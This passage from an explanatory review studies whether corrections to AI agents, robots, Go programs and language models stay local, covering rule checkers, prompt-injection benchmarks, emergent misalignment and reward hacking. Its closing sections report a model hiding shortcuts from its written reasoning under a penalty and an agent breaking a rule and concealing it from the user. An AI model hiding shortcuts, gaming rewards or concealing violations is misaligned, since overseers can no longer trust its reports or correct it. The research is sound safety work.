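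If the rule misses the original case, the model broadens it. If it matches cases it shouldn't, the model narrows it, for example to one vendor or a range of amounts. After three attempts, the expert sees the rule with a warning about any unintended matches that remain. No rule takes effect without the expert's approval, and the system keeps backups so people can undo a change.

Automatically narrowing a rule can make it too specific. A rule restricted to one vendor would leave the same error uncorrected in any matching invoices from other vendors that contain it. As with "slower in this aisle", the reviewer may or may not have wanted the rule to apply elsewhere.

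Agent Gym corrects the agent's finished output rather than blocking tool calls as AgentSpec does. Code detects each known error, so the same output always triggers the same rules. But a language model may write the correction, and it could fill in a wrong value even when the code has correctly found the error.

The testing loop establishes that a rule's format is valid and that the rule matches the original case, and it shows the rule's effects on a sample. This falls short of the guarantee of correctness that the paper describes. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues built the system for invoices only and report no accuracy figures. Approval ensures that someone who knows the business has seen each rule and is responsible for it.

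### Proving that the checker follows the rules

A checker is itself a program and can have bugs. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote theirs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs about programs. An organisation's written rules become a formal rulebook, and LeanGuard allows a tool call only if

- at least one rule permits the call,
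- the call meets every requirement that applies,
- no prohibition applies, and
- every check runs without an error.

The last condition means that LeanGuard refuses calls with missing information. If the dispatcher left the route out of a call, LeanGuard would refuse the call instead of treating the missing route as one that avoids aisle 7.

Requirements can also refer to earlier events. For example, the agent may have to read an order before changing it, and the customer may have to confirm that exact change. LeanGuard checks the company's database and its own log for evidence, so the agent can't meet a requirement by claiming that the customer agreed. *NOMOS* (2026) also compiles written rules into checks on tool calls and ignores the model's claims. It reaches each decision in microseconds without calling a language model.

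Sankar and colleagues prove that every call LeanGuard allows satisfies the formal rulebook. The agent therefore can't make a forbidden change, provided the evidence matches the real state of the system and every call that matters passes through the checker. This resembles the every-step guarantee of a shield, but LeanGuard doesn't compute a losing set, so an agent could make a permitted booking that the rules later forbid it to cancel.

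In customer-service tests with five models, agents carried out at least 33 calls forbidden by the rulebook when they ran without LeanGuard, and none when they ran with it. The share of completed tasks fell from 72.7% to 68.9% with LeanGuard when the agent was told only that its call had failed. When the agent was also told which rule it had broken and given a hint, the share was 70.9%, which was not a statistically significant drop.

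A second benchmark tested attacks that try to make the agent follow malicious instructions. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, mainly because the researchers had let the agents read data but not change it. In telecom, where the legitimate tasks needed no changes, success on them stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

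### What the proof leaves out

The proof doesn't show that the formal rulebook matches what people meant. If an engineer types 5.0 instead of 0.5 for the aisle's speed limit, LeanGuard will enforce the limit as written, at 5 metres per second. For the customer-service tests, a language model drafted the rules and people corrected them by hand. Those rules covered only requirements that a check on tool calls can enforce. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which presents another rule-based checker, also warns that a rule may always give the same answer and still be wrong or incomplete.

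The proof also doesn't cover actions that avoid the checker. If the dispatcher can run commands on the warehouse server as well as call `dispatch_robot`, it could reach the fleet software directly, and the aisle rule would never apply. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) therefore recommends that the operating system and the network force all tool calls through the checker. In practice, agents do sometimes work around restrictions.

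Tool calls that are each permitted can cause harm in combination. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a password file and to contact an outside server, but doing one after the other could leak the passwords. LeanGuard can forbid such a sequence if someone has anticipated it. Detecting unfamiliar combinations may require statistical methods, which don't give a definite answer.

The records can be wrong. A person or a program has to turn "yeah, go ahead" in a chat into a record that the customer agreed to a specific change, and the proof takes that record as given. In the experiments, a separate language model created the confirmations, and some were wrong.

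Finally, an agent can cause harm without calling a tool, for example by telling a customer the wrong amount for a bill. Sankar and colleagues looked at attacks in customer service and travel that caused harm only through the agent's reply. These attacks still succeeded in 30.2% of cases with LeanGuard, compared with 41.0% without it.

### Rules for a program and rules for a judge

A program can check whether the agent obeyed a correction if that depends only on recorded facts, but a person or a language model has to judge if it depends on meaning.

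| Correction | How to check it | What engineers can promise |
|---|---|---|
| "At most 0.5 m/s in aisle 7" | Code reads the route and speed | No call above the limit runs, if every call passes through correct code and the fields are accurate |
| "Get the customer's approval before changing an order" | Code looks for a matching approval | No change without a recorded approval, though the record may be wrong |
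| "Keep comments that explain a workaround" | A model compares the old and new files | An error rate measured on test cases |
| "Don't mislead customers about their bill" | A model reads the reply before it goes out | An error rate measured on test cases |

A judge can have a low error rate. TellOnce's judge made three mistakes on 48 test files, two of them false alarms. But the test covered only six rules, and a different rule or an unusual file could produce more errors.

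Many corrections need both code and a model to check them. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, which uses code to check facts in the tool records and a model to answer questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for a cancellation. In a single trial on 50 airline tasks, an agent succeeded on 50.0% without checks, 57.1% with the model alone, 68.0% with code alone, and 72.0% with both. Adding the model to the code gained only two tasks, which could be chance.

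JevAct's checks also missed many mistakes because they covered only the company's rules. In another set of airline and telecom calls, 42 of the 101 wrong ones failed none of the questions the system had compiled from those rules. An agent can follow every rule and still book a flight the customer didn't ask for.

Even a rule checked in code isn't guaranteed to hold if the system eventually bypasses the check. After two rejected attempts, JevAct runs the agent's next proposal without checking it, so that a faulty check can't block the agent forever. To enforce a hard limit, the system must instead refuse the call or ask a person when attempts run out.

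Engineers can sometimes replace a judgment with a condition that code can check, as they did when "slower" became 0.5 metres per second. "Ask me before risky payments" could become "ask me before any payment over $100 or to a new recipient". The program will then ask about some harmless payments and allow a suspicious $90 payment to an old supplier. That loss of nuance is often worth accepting when a mistake would be expensive or irreversible. For the tone of an email, a model's judgment usually works better.

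## Do corrections to robot and game-playing agents stay local?

A certified repair includes a proof of which behaviors it leaves unchanged, but such repairs are possible only for small controllers. For larger robot policies and game-playing programs, engineers have to correct the agent, run it again and count the behaviors that changed.

### Counting repairs and losses

The fairest way to compare the old and corrected policies is to run both from the same starting conditions. The *repair rate* is the share of earlier failures that now succeed. The *regression rate* is the share of earlier successes that now fail.

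Suppose engineers repeat 100 warehouse deliveries, 30 of which go through aisle 7. A delivery succeeds if the bin arrives on time and the robot keeps to the aisle's speed limit. The old policy failed on all 30 and succeeded on the other 70.

| | Succeeds after the fix | Fails after the fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded before | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Failed before | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

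The repair rate is 24/30 = 80% and the regression rate is 7/70 = 10%. Overall success rises from 70% to 87%. A more cautious fix that repaired 17 deliveries and lost none would have a repair rate of 57% and a regression rate of zero. Overall success would be 87% with either fix, but a reviewer who asked for a change in one aisle would much prefer the second.

### Replacing only the flawed moment

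A robot that learns by imitating people also learns their mistakes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REDIRECT*, trained policies on 100 good demonstrations and 30 flawed ones per task. In one simulated task, the flawed demonstrations aimed the gripper 5 centimetres away from where it should have grasped a cube. A reviewer only has to sort whole recordings into good and flawed, and the method then works in three steps:

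1. *Find the departure.* At each moment when the arm starts moving or reverses, the method looks up four good demonstrations with a similar position, motion and camera view. It takes the most typical of the four and measures how far the flawed demonstration's next actions differ from it. The departure is the moment at which this difference jumps most, relative to the usual differences between good demonstrations.
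2. *Substitute a good continuation.* For the camera images within five frames of the departure, the policy learns to produce the actions of one good demonstration. Taking them all from the same recording avoids splicing together movements that don't fit.
3. *Protect the rest.* Each training step also includes good demonstrations, and the method removes any part of the correction that works against them.

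The third step uses *gradients*, which list how the error would change with each weight. Let r be the gradient for imitating the good demonstrations and e the gradient for the correction, rescaled to 0.32 times the length of r. If their dot product e·r is negative, the two conflict, and the method replaces e with

e′ = e − (e·r / r·r) r

For example, if r = (1, 0) and e = (−0.2, 0.25), then e·r = −0.2 and e′ = (0, 0.25). The training step uses r + e′ = (1, 0.25), so the correction no longer cancels part of r.

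For the warehouse robot, the good recordings would show someone driving slowly into aisle 7. They would start to differ from the flawed ones when the driver begins to brake, so the method should place the correction on the approach to the aisle.

Zhang and colleagues set a compute budget of 1% of that used for full training and tested the policies from 100 new starting positions in each of three simulated tasks. The table shows the results as parts of the method are added one at a time.

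| Training | Success | Earlier failures repaired | Earlier successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 68.2% | – | – |
| Substituted continuations only | 39.0% | 33.4% | 58.6% |
| Good demonstrations added | 86.0% | 75.5% | 8.5% |
| Correction gradient rescaled | 88.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% |
| Opposing part removed (full method) | 90.3% | 81.2% | 5.0% |

Most of the protection comes from continuing to train on good demonstrations. Removing the opposing part of the gradient helps, but much less.

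Ordinary fine-tuning on the good demonstrations reached only 73.7% with the same computation, while retraining from scratch without the flawed demonstrations reached 93.1%. Fine-tuning may be slow because it never trains on the images from the flawed recordings, where the policy needs a different action. In a test where a real arm had to put one cup inside another, the uncorrected policy and the fine-tuned policy each succeeded in 2 of 20 trials. Fine-tuning with four times the computation raised this to 15, while REDIRECT reached 17 without the extra computation. In a simulated test with several kinds of flaw, fine-tuning lost 19.6% of earlier successes and REDIRECT lost 12.7%.

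The researchers don't claim that their method is guaranteed to preserve good behavior. The formula removes the conflict from the gradient, but AdamW, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, rescales each weight's change separately and can reintroduce the conflict. A gradient also predicts only the effect of very small changes. When the team replayed 2,250 training steps, only 9 conflicted with the good demonstrations sampled for that step, but the robots lost 5% of their earlier successes. A step can reduce the average imitation error and still spoil a movement that a task depends on.

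Even a fix that breaks only 5% of successful cases can do more harm than good if the original fault is rare. Suppose a robot fails in 2% of its deliveries, and a fix, like REDIRECT, repairs about 80% of failures and breaks 5% of successes. In 1,000 deliveries it would repair about 16 failures and cause 49 new ones. At these rates, a fix reduces total failures only if the robot was failing in more than about 6% of deliveries.

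### Limiting when and how far the policy changes

Engineers can avoid changes to shared weights by freezing the old policy and adding a correction to its output, as BEE does. ARC, the method in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, computes

action = old action + g × correction

where the gate g is 0 or 1. With the gate closed, the robot does exactly what the old policy would do in that state. The gate is the trigger described earlier, which the researchers trained on the moments just before a person stepped in.

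ARC also restricts the direction of the correction. The robot arm has seven joints, but in each task two or three fixed combinations of joint movements accounted for at least 96% of the squared size of people's adjustments. ARC tries corrections along those directions and learns from the task reward which ones work. The average success rate rose from 33.3% to 75.0%. In 12 trials per task, successes rose from 7 to 12 in stacking trays, from 3 to 7 in inserting a marker and from 2 to 8 in stacking cups.

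The researchers also trained a version that copied people's corrections through the same gate. It did slightly better than the old policy on the marker and the cups, but its successes in stacking trays fell from 7 to 3. So a correction can be confined to a few moments and still ruin the rest of the run. One reason may be that people chose each adjustment for the robot's state at the time, and a slightly different state needs a different adjustment.

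*CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) limits the size of the correction. A reviewer gives relative feedback such as "more to the left", and a separate network learns to adjust the policy's actions accordingly, up to a maximum angle. In the simulated tests, a program gave the feedback in place of a reviewer.

A 15-degree error in a walking robot's distance sensor had cut its success rate from 93% to 72%. About 500 pieces of feedback and a limit of 60 degrees raised it to 82%. In another test, the feedback was meant to make the robot pass obstacles on a preferred side. It did so in 96% of cases, and its success rate rose from 80% to 83%.

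The method failed when the robot had to adapt to a building with narrow corridors and doorways, unlike those it had trained in. With the 60-degree limit on changes of direction, success fell from 68% to 65% and collisions rose from 4% to 8%. With a 180-degree limit, success fell to 61% and collisions rose to 21%. A planning program reached 93% success with the 180-degree limit but only 73% with the 60-degree limit. The building required large changes of direction, which the network did not learn to make reliably, so the 60-degree limit kept the results from getting much worse but also ruled out most of the possible improvement.

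### Corrections that carry over to new scenes

A correction stored as a change in joint angles applies only where the same movement is right. Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, store the reason for the correction instead. A person takes over the robot, shows a better movement and describes the problem, for example that the mug must not hit the coffee machine. A vision-language model turns this into a short program:

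cost = gate × (violation + λ × lack of task progress)

The gate is 1 when the correction is relevant, such as when the mug is close to the machine. λ sets how much progress counts. The program must penalize the robot's behavior before the intervention more than the person's correction. If it doesn't, the model revises the program, up to a fixed number of times.

While the robot works, the system locates the same objects in the new scene. When the violation exceeds a threshold learned from the interventions, the system uses the frozen policy to generate several possible movements, predicts their results and carries out the one with the lowest cost.

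Bahety and colleagues collected 5 to 8 corrections for each of three simulated kitchen tasks. They tested the robot at three levels of novelty: the same starting state as the correction, new object positions in the same kitchen, and kitchens the robot had not seen. Fine-tuning on the corrections helped only when the starting state was the same, while their method improved success at all three levels. In a separate test of placing a mug in new positions, their method reached 84% success after 8 corrections, compared with 28% for fine-tuning on at least as many.

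The researchers then took a program learned from a single correction, "avoid colliding with the steam handle", and steered the arm toward the handle in ten new scenes. The program detected the danger and prevented the collision every time. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. All ten trials called for a correction, so they don't show how often the program would make an unnecessary one. The researchers say the checks can't guarantee that the program captures the person's intention in every situation. The system also can't prevent a failure if none of its candidate movements would avoid that failure.

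In *AeroRSI* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a simulated drone generates its own corrections. When a flight fails, the simulator returns to a point up to 16 actions earlier and tries other actions, some sampled from the drone's policy and some from simple rules such as "climb". The policy then continues the flight after each action. The system keeps only the actions after which the flight goes well twice, and trains the policy on them.

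The second part of this check matters most. Training on untested actions from the rules raised success from 46.4% to 49.2%, while keeping only the actions from which the policy could continue flying successfully raised it to 61.6%. As in the tray-stacking test, a correction has to suit what the policy does next.

After three rounds of training with both sources of actions, the gains depended on how unfamiliar the test was.

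| Test routes | Before | After three rounds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps used in training | 48.4% | 75.3% | 26.9 |
| New target objects | 56.4% | 82.2% | 25.8 |
| New maps | 36.9% | 46.2% | 9.4 |

The corrections carried over almost fully to new objects, but only about a third of the gain carried over to new maps.

### Drift that the success rate misses

Many of AeroRSI's repairs involve turning, so a drone that trains only on repairs starts to turn more everywhere. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues devote a fifth of the training weight to states that need no repair, where the policy is trained to repeat its own current actions. Without these states, overall success after the first round was almost the same (57.5% instead of 57.6%), but the drone turned in 19.6% of its actions instead of 15.8% and collided on 32.0% of routes instead of 29.5%.

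Some drift remained even with this protection. Over three rounds, the median peak altitude of a flight rose from 10 to 36 metres because many repairs climb over obstacles. With a ceiling of 15 metres, the drone still kept 13.2 of its 16.2 points of improvement on the routes tested. A reviewer who had asked only for fewer collisions might be surprised by the new altitude, and a test that only counts arrivals wouldn't show it.

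Regressions are hard to count here because flying the same policy twice changes the result on about a quarter of the 3,005 test routes. If these changes go equally in both directions, around 375 routes (27% of the original policy's successes) would turn from success to failure by chance. The paper's significance test implies that the policy after three rounds failed on about 270 (19%) of the routes where the original had succeeded. That is fewer than chance alone would produce, so it isn't evidence of damage, but it doesn't rule out damage on particular routes. Checking for that would require flying each route several times with both policies.

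Later policies could still fly on successfully from 87–89% of the first round's repairs, but new failures appeared elsewhere. On training routes where both the original policy and its first successor failed, the two failures were typically 40 metres apart, compared with 13 metres when one policy flew the same route twice. Since a flight ends at its first failure, repairing one can expose another farther along the route.

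### When an opponent searches for the gap

All these tests used starting conditions from a fixed list or chosen at random, but an opponent in a game can look for cases the correction missed.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a weakness in KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. An attacking program lets KataGo form a ring of connected stones and then captures it, because KataGo detects the danger too late. The attacking program won 97% of its games against the version of KataGo it had trained on, although it loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers learned to carry out the same attack without a computer's help.

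KataGo's developers responded with a local correction. From December 2022, they started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from such positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the corrected program never lost to the original attacker. When they trained that attacker further against the corrected program, its win rate rose from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defence had. The new attack was a slight variant of the old one.

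The attacker and defender then took turns training for nine rounds. Given enough time to search for moves, the final defender almost always beat the attackers it had trained against. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games when the defender used 512 search steps per move. This attacker won only 4% at 4,096 steps, so the training had made the defender harder to beat. The last attacker in the series, which the defender had not yet trained against, still won 42% of games at 65,536 steps.

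All the attacks in the series used a ring of stones, but the ring's size, its position and the stones inside it varied. Human players find these variants about equally easy to defend against. The program had learned to answer the examples without learning the general rule a person would take from them.

A different kind of network had the same weakness and lost 78% of games to an attacker fine-tuned against it. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against many more attacks or training a whole population of players.

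Later work on other games gives mixed support for these suggestions. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies for the fighting game Street Fighter were harder to exploit if they had trained against other learning players, including a league of them. But a newly trained opponent eventually won more than half its games against policies from every method. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) is more encouraging. It trains agents for a small coin-collecting game against adversaries that look for weaknesses without ruining their own results. Some agents scored well against several types of attack, though a small game leaves an attacker fewer variants to try than Go does.

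Stronger KataGo networks have also come out since the 2024 tests, most recently in April 2026. Their ratings come from games against other KataGo networks, so they don't measure how well the networks resist an attacker built to beat them. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, training to fix particular blind spots continued through 2025. In an extreme example of lost behavior from the same source, a network fine-tuned for months only on 9×9 boards became one of the strongest at that size but can no longer accurately judge positions on other sizes.

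### What the tests imply about transfer

The studies differ most in how far their tests go beyond the situations people or programs had corrected.

| Correction | Situations like the corrected ones | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | Success rose from 33% to 75% | Not tested |
| REDIRECT | Success rose from 68% to 90% | Not tested |
| CueLearner, shifted sensor | Success rose from 72% to 82% | Not tested |
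| Fine-tuning on kitchen corrections | Improved | No improvement |
| OopsieRecover | Improved | Improved in new kitchens |
| AeroRSI | Success rose from 48% to 75% | Success rose from 37% to 46% on new maps |
| KataGo, trained on known attacks | No losses to the original attacker | Lost up to 92% of games to a retrained one |

REDIRECT's starting positions were new but came from the same range as in training. We therefore can't tell from its 90% result what would happen with a different object or room, and Zhang and colleagues limit their claims accordingly. This matters because in the kitchen experiment, fine-tuning would also have looked like a successful correction if only the first level of tests had been run.

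Go is a harsher test than most robots face. People in a warehouse don't spend weeks searching for the one approach on which the robot still drives too fast, so a 92% loss rate against an attacker doesn't mean that a corrected robot would often fail. But the Go results show that a program can handle every known example and still fail on a variant that looks the same to a person. For a robot, that variant could be a heavier load or a wet floor.

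Reviewers also don't always want a correction to transfer. If a program like OopsieRecover's stored the aisle rule as "slow down near a side door", a test of transfer would count every such slowdown as a success, even if the reviewer meant only aisle 7. Someone therefore has to write down, before testing, whether the robot should slow down in each new situation.

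## Do corrections to language models stay local?

The aisle rule applies to a place on a map. A correction to a language model, such as "no emojis when drafting emails to my boss", usually applies to a kind of request, and nobody can list every way a user might word that request. The correction may affect other writing, miss some of the emails the user had in mind, or hide the fault without removing it.

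### Spreading to other requests

In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of the first problem. They found that models given feedback in the prompt often applied it to requests where it was irrelevant. Their opening example is a request to leave out emojis when writing to a boss, which a model may also apply to messages to friends.

Their remedy, C3PO, fine-tunes the model on examples of where the correction applies and where it doesn't. GPT-4 turns the user's sentence into categories of situations and writes prompts for each. The training data have three parts, shown here for the emoji request:

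- *In scope:* prompts such as "Tell my boss I'll be late on Monday". The model writes its usual email, then revises it to follow the correction.
- *Near scope:* prompts that look similar but fall outside the correction, such as an email to a friend about the boss. The model's usual answers stay as they are.
- *Out of scope:* unrelated prompts from an existing collection, also with the model's usual answers.

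Training then minimizes

L = L_DPO(in scope) + λ₁·L_SFT(out of scope) + λ₂·L_SFT(near scope)

The first term is *direct preference optimization*, which for each pair of emails is

−log σ( log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] )

Here y⁺ is the revised email, y⁻ is the original, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Before training, π equals π₀, so both inner logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the revised email and halves that of the original, the difference becomes log 4 and the loss falls to −log 0.8 ≈ 0.22. The other two terms rise when the model becomes less likely to give its old answers outside the scope. These penalties discourage changes there but don't guarantee that none will occur.

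Stephan and colleagues tested 100 corrections on Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. They compared each new answer with the original model's answer to the same prompt. The first score below runs from −1 to 1, and the second from 0 to 1.

| Method | Follows the correction in scope | Changes behavior outside the scope |
|---|---|---|
| Correction in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Same, but the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
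| Fine-tuning on the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Same, plus the old answers outside the scope | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Preference optimization alone | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The paper reports a 30% reduction in overgeneralization, but by these averages the change outside the scope was 0.35 lower than with prompting, a relative reduction of about 70%. Some of the remaining 0.15 may be noise, because even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt. Preference optimization alone did worst on both measures, so the examples outside the scope seem to matter as much here as the good demonstrations did in REDIRECT.

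Adding a safeguard to either of the simpler methods made the correction spread less, but the model then followed it less often where it applied. The model also followed corrections somewhat less often with C3PO than with prompting. When the researchers replaced C3PO's penalty with a stricter one, which matched the old model's full probabilities for each next word, adherence in scope fell substantially.

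GPT-4 also sets the limits of the correction's scope, without input from the user. If it classifies an email to the boss's assistant as near scope, C3PO trains the model to keep the emojis in such emails. For the warehouse dispatcher, good near-scope examples would be orders through aisle 8 and orders that mention aisle 7 but don't pass through it. A reviewer could check a page of these examples in a few minutes.

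### Narrow training, broad misconduct

The effects of fine-tuning can spread far beyond style. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on code with security holes. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

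The controls in that experiment matter to anyone who makes corrections. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the code was insecure but the data presented it as educational. So the effect must depend on the purpose the examples imply as well as on the security holes in the code.

Later studies reproduced the effect with other data. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models, fine-tuned respectively on medical, financial and sports data, each answered 168 prompts on other subjects eight times. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

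These rates depend heavily on the model and on the questions. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models with public weights on 13 data sets that other researchers had used to produce the effect. They then scored eight kinds of misconduct on 3,202 test items and left out any item on the subject of the training data, since a model trained to give bad medical advice has not spread anything by giving more of it. Their measure is

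Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

Δ is the increase in the misconduct rate after fine-tuning, divided by the largest increase possible. If a model deceived on 60% of items before fine-tuning and 77% after, Δ is 0.17/0.40 ≈ 0.43.

The average Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Both extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on ability tests, so some of its bad answers may reflect damaged abilities rather than a change in conduct. The researchers suspect that their training method reached only part of Qwen's unusual architecture. They also ran each combination of model and data only once.

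Most earlier studies used a small set of questions, often the eight from the original experiment, and reported a single rate. On those eight questions, the average rate of misaligned answers from the models trained on insecure code was 0.00, but their Δ for discrimination was 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misconduct. A team that runs a short, general safety test after a correction could easily miss such a change.

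*Reward hacking*, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, can also spread. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training on examples of reward hacking that did minor harm raised the rate of successful reward hacking on tasks with serious harm from 28% to 78%. The tasks were synthetic and shared a similar structure, so this is a smaller generalization than from code to violence.

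### Why it spreads, and what reduces it

Domingues and colleagues group the explanations into three families. In the first, the model already contains something like a misaligned character, and fine-tuning strengthens it. In the second, the model picks up the intent or context that the data imply, which fits the result with educational code. In the third, the effect comes from the training process itself. The evidence for each comes from different models and data, so nobody has yet properly tested them against one another.

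In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared how fine-tuning shifted a model's internal activations on the training prompts and on the test questions, and found moderate to high overlap. Activations recorded before the fine-tuning also helped predict how well aligned the model's answer to each question would be afterward. This resembles how an edit to aisle 7 also affects aisle 8 when the two have similar keys. The team also varied the learning schedule in search of a solution that stayed narrow, but found none that fitted the training data equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

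The known mitigations for emergent misalignment are partial. Domingues and colleagues report that extra penalties during training and safety limits on the weight changes reduce it but don't remove it. Some other interventions only hide it.

### Does this apply to harmless corrections?

A correction such as "no emojis" is very different from training on insecure code or bad medical advice. For 12 of their 13 data sets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. Misconduct hardly rose in these controls, which is reassuring for a reviewer whose corrected examples are sound. But the benchmark measures only misconduct, so a model that had become curt or timid everywhere could still pass.

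Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) report less reassuring results in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*. They fine-tuned models on harmless but odd preferences. The share of coherent answers that were misaligned was 5.9% after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones, compared with 4.0% in another team's study of misaligned code. The training may also have damaged the models, since 282 of the aesthetic model's 1,200 answers were too incoherent to count.

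In the most relevant study, *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on small sets of polished, factually defensible answers that passed content moderation. They then asked the model about subjects absent from the training data, from criminal justice to vacation planning, and used a judge model to score the political lean of each answer.

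| Training data | Examples | Average shift on other subjects (negative = rightward) |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, right-leaning | 200 | −0.19 |
| Economics, left-leaning | 200 | +0.17 |
| Business advice, right-leaning | 62 | −0.14 |
| Business advice, left-leaning | 62 | +0.13 |
| Workplace guidance in one house style | 50 | +0.15 |

The last row looks most like an ordinary correction. Its 50 answers covered hiring, performance reviews and workplace conflicts, and treated individual problems as matters of structure and compliance. A company could easily ask for that style, and these answers shifted the model's politics almost as much as 200 left-leaning economics answers did.

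Some effects were worse than a political tilt. After training on right-leaning economics, the model gave extreme answers to neutral questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?" 28% of the time, up from 0%. Its arithmetic score stayed within a percentage point of the original, so testing its ability would not have revealed the problem.

After economics training, the shift was largest on political subjects, but it also reached everyday ones such as food choices. Only a set of control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, showed almost no change. Rewriting the same answers in a neutral assistant's tone weakened the effect. On a separate benchmark of public opinion questions, the partisan score moved only from +0.05 to +0.01 or +0.07. Gemma-3, a smaller model, also shifted less.

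Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data reduced the shift, but unevenly. The model trained to lean right still shifted significantly in 2 of 10 areas. The model trained to lean left kept about half its shift and still differed significantly in all 10. C3PO's near-scope data might work better because they are close to the limit of where a correction applies, but Graham and colleagues tested only generic data.

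They also tried to preview the effects of fine-tuning without any training, by putting five of the training examples into the original model's prompt. This often shifted the model's behavior in the same direction as fine-tuning, though less far. But it failed to reproduce the broad misconduct caused by fine-tuning on insecure code, so fine-tuning can cause problems that the preview doesn't show.

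Emergent misalignment is therefore weak evidence that a request about emojis will make a model dangerous, but better evidence that corrections that carry an attitude can spread that attitude to other situations. If engineers fine-tune the dispatcher on several hundred anxious messages about aisle 7, it may show the same anxiety about every aisle.

### Reaching too little

The opposite failure, in which a correction doesn't apply where it should, gets less attention, partly because it looks like the original fault. C3PO's tests would catch only some of these cases, because the test prompts came from the same 32 categories as the training prompts. A good score shows that the correction holds for new requests of familiar kinds, but it is little evidence of whether the correction holds for a request in another language or at the fortieth step of a long task.

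A correction can fail when the question is reworded. After Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL with a cap on weight changes, the model often no longer gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one when they reworded the question.

*Learning to Repair* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2021), an older experiment, separates following a correction from recognizing when it applies. In it, a frozen model wrote step-by-step plans for everyday goals. If a plan had someone driving before getting into the car, a user could write "get in a car before driving", and a second model would turn the remark into an edit. The system also stored the remark to use on similar plans later.

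Accuracy improved by up to 30 percentage points when the system was given the right remark, but by at most 7 points when it had to find a suitable one from past cases. The system's repairs also varied with the remark's wording. When several people phrased the same correction differently, the repairs were identical only about 60% of the time, although many of the differing repairs meant nearly the same thing.

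Current models handle paraphrases far better than a system from 2021, but they still have to identify when a correction applies. Agents in the TellOnce tests broke many rules on long tasks even when the relevant text was in their context. The response format may also matter. Domingues and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dickson in which measured misalignment depended strongly on format, so a fix tested only in ordinary chat may not hold when the model fills in a form.

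Training a model to behave more consistently is a possible remedy, but it can also entrench the model's faults because it works on whatever the model already does. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) studies this risk in models with deliberately planted faults, such as confirming users' wrong answers.

For the dispatcher, checking the tool call avoids much of this problem. An order may arrive in Spanish or refer to "the aisle with the side door", but the call to the fleet software still contains a route and a speed. The check only has to read those two fields, whereas a fix trained into the model has to work for every version of the order.

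### Moving the fault out of sight

Google found a case where a correction made a model's behavior look better and become worse. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning the shortcuts. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

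- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 were silent and 89 were open. At the end there would be 126, with 46 silent and 80 open. A reviewer who relied on the reasoning would see slightly fewer shortcuts, even though the number they couldn't see had about quadrupled.

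In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is the likely cause of the change. The run was small and not part of any released model, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Google cites the result to show why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

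An agent's reasoning can be the only evidence that it broke a rule. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent that received an unexpected reply from a tool. In its reasoning, the agent recognized an explicit rule and a safe way to refuse, but it broke the rule and hid this from the user. Someone who read only the final answer would have had no reason to correct it.

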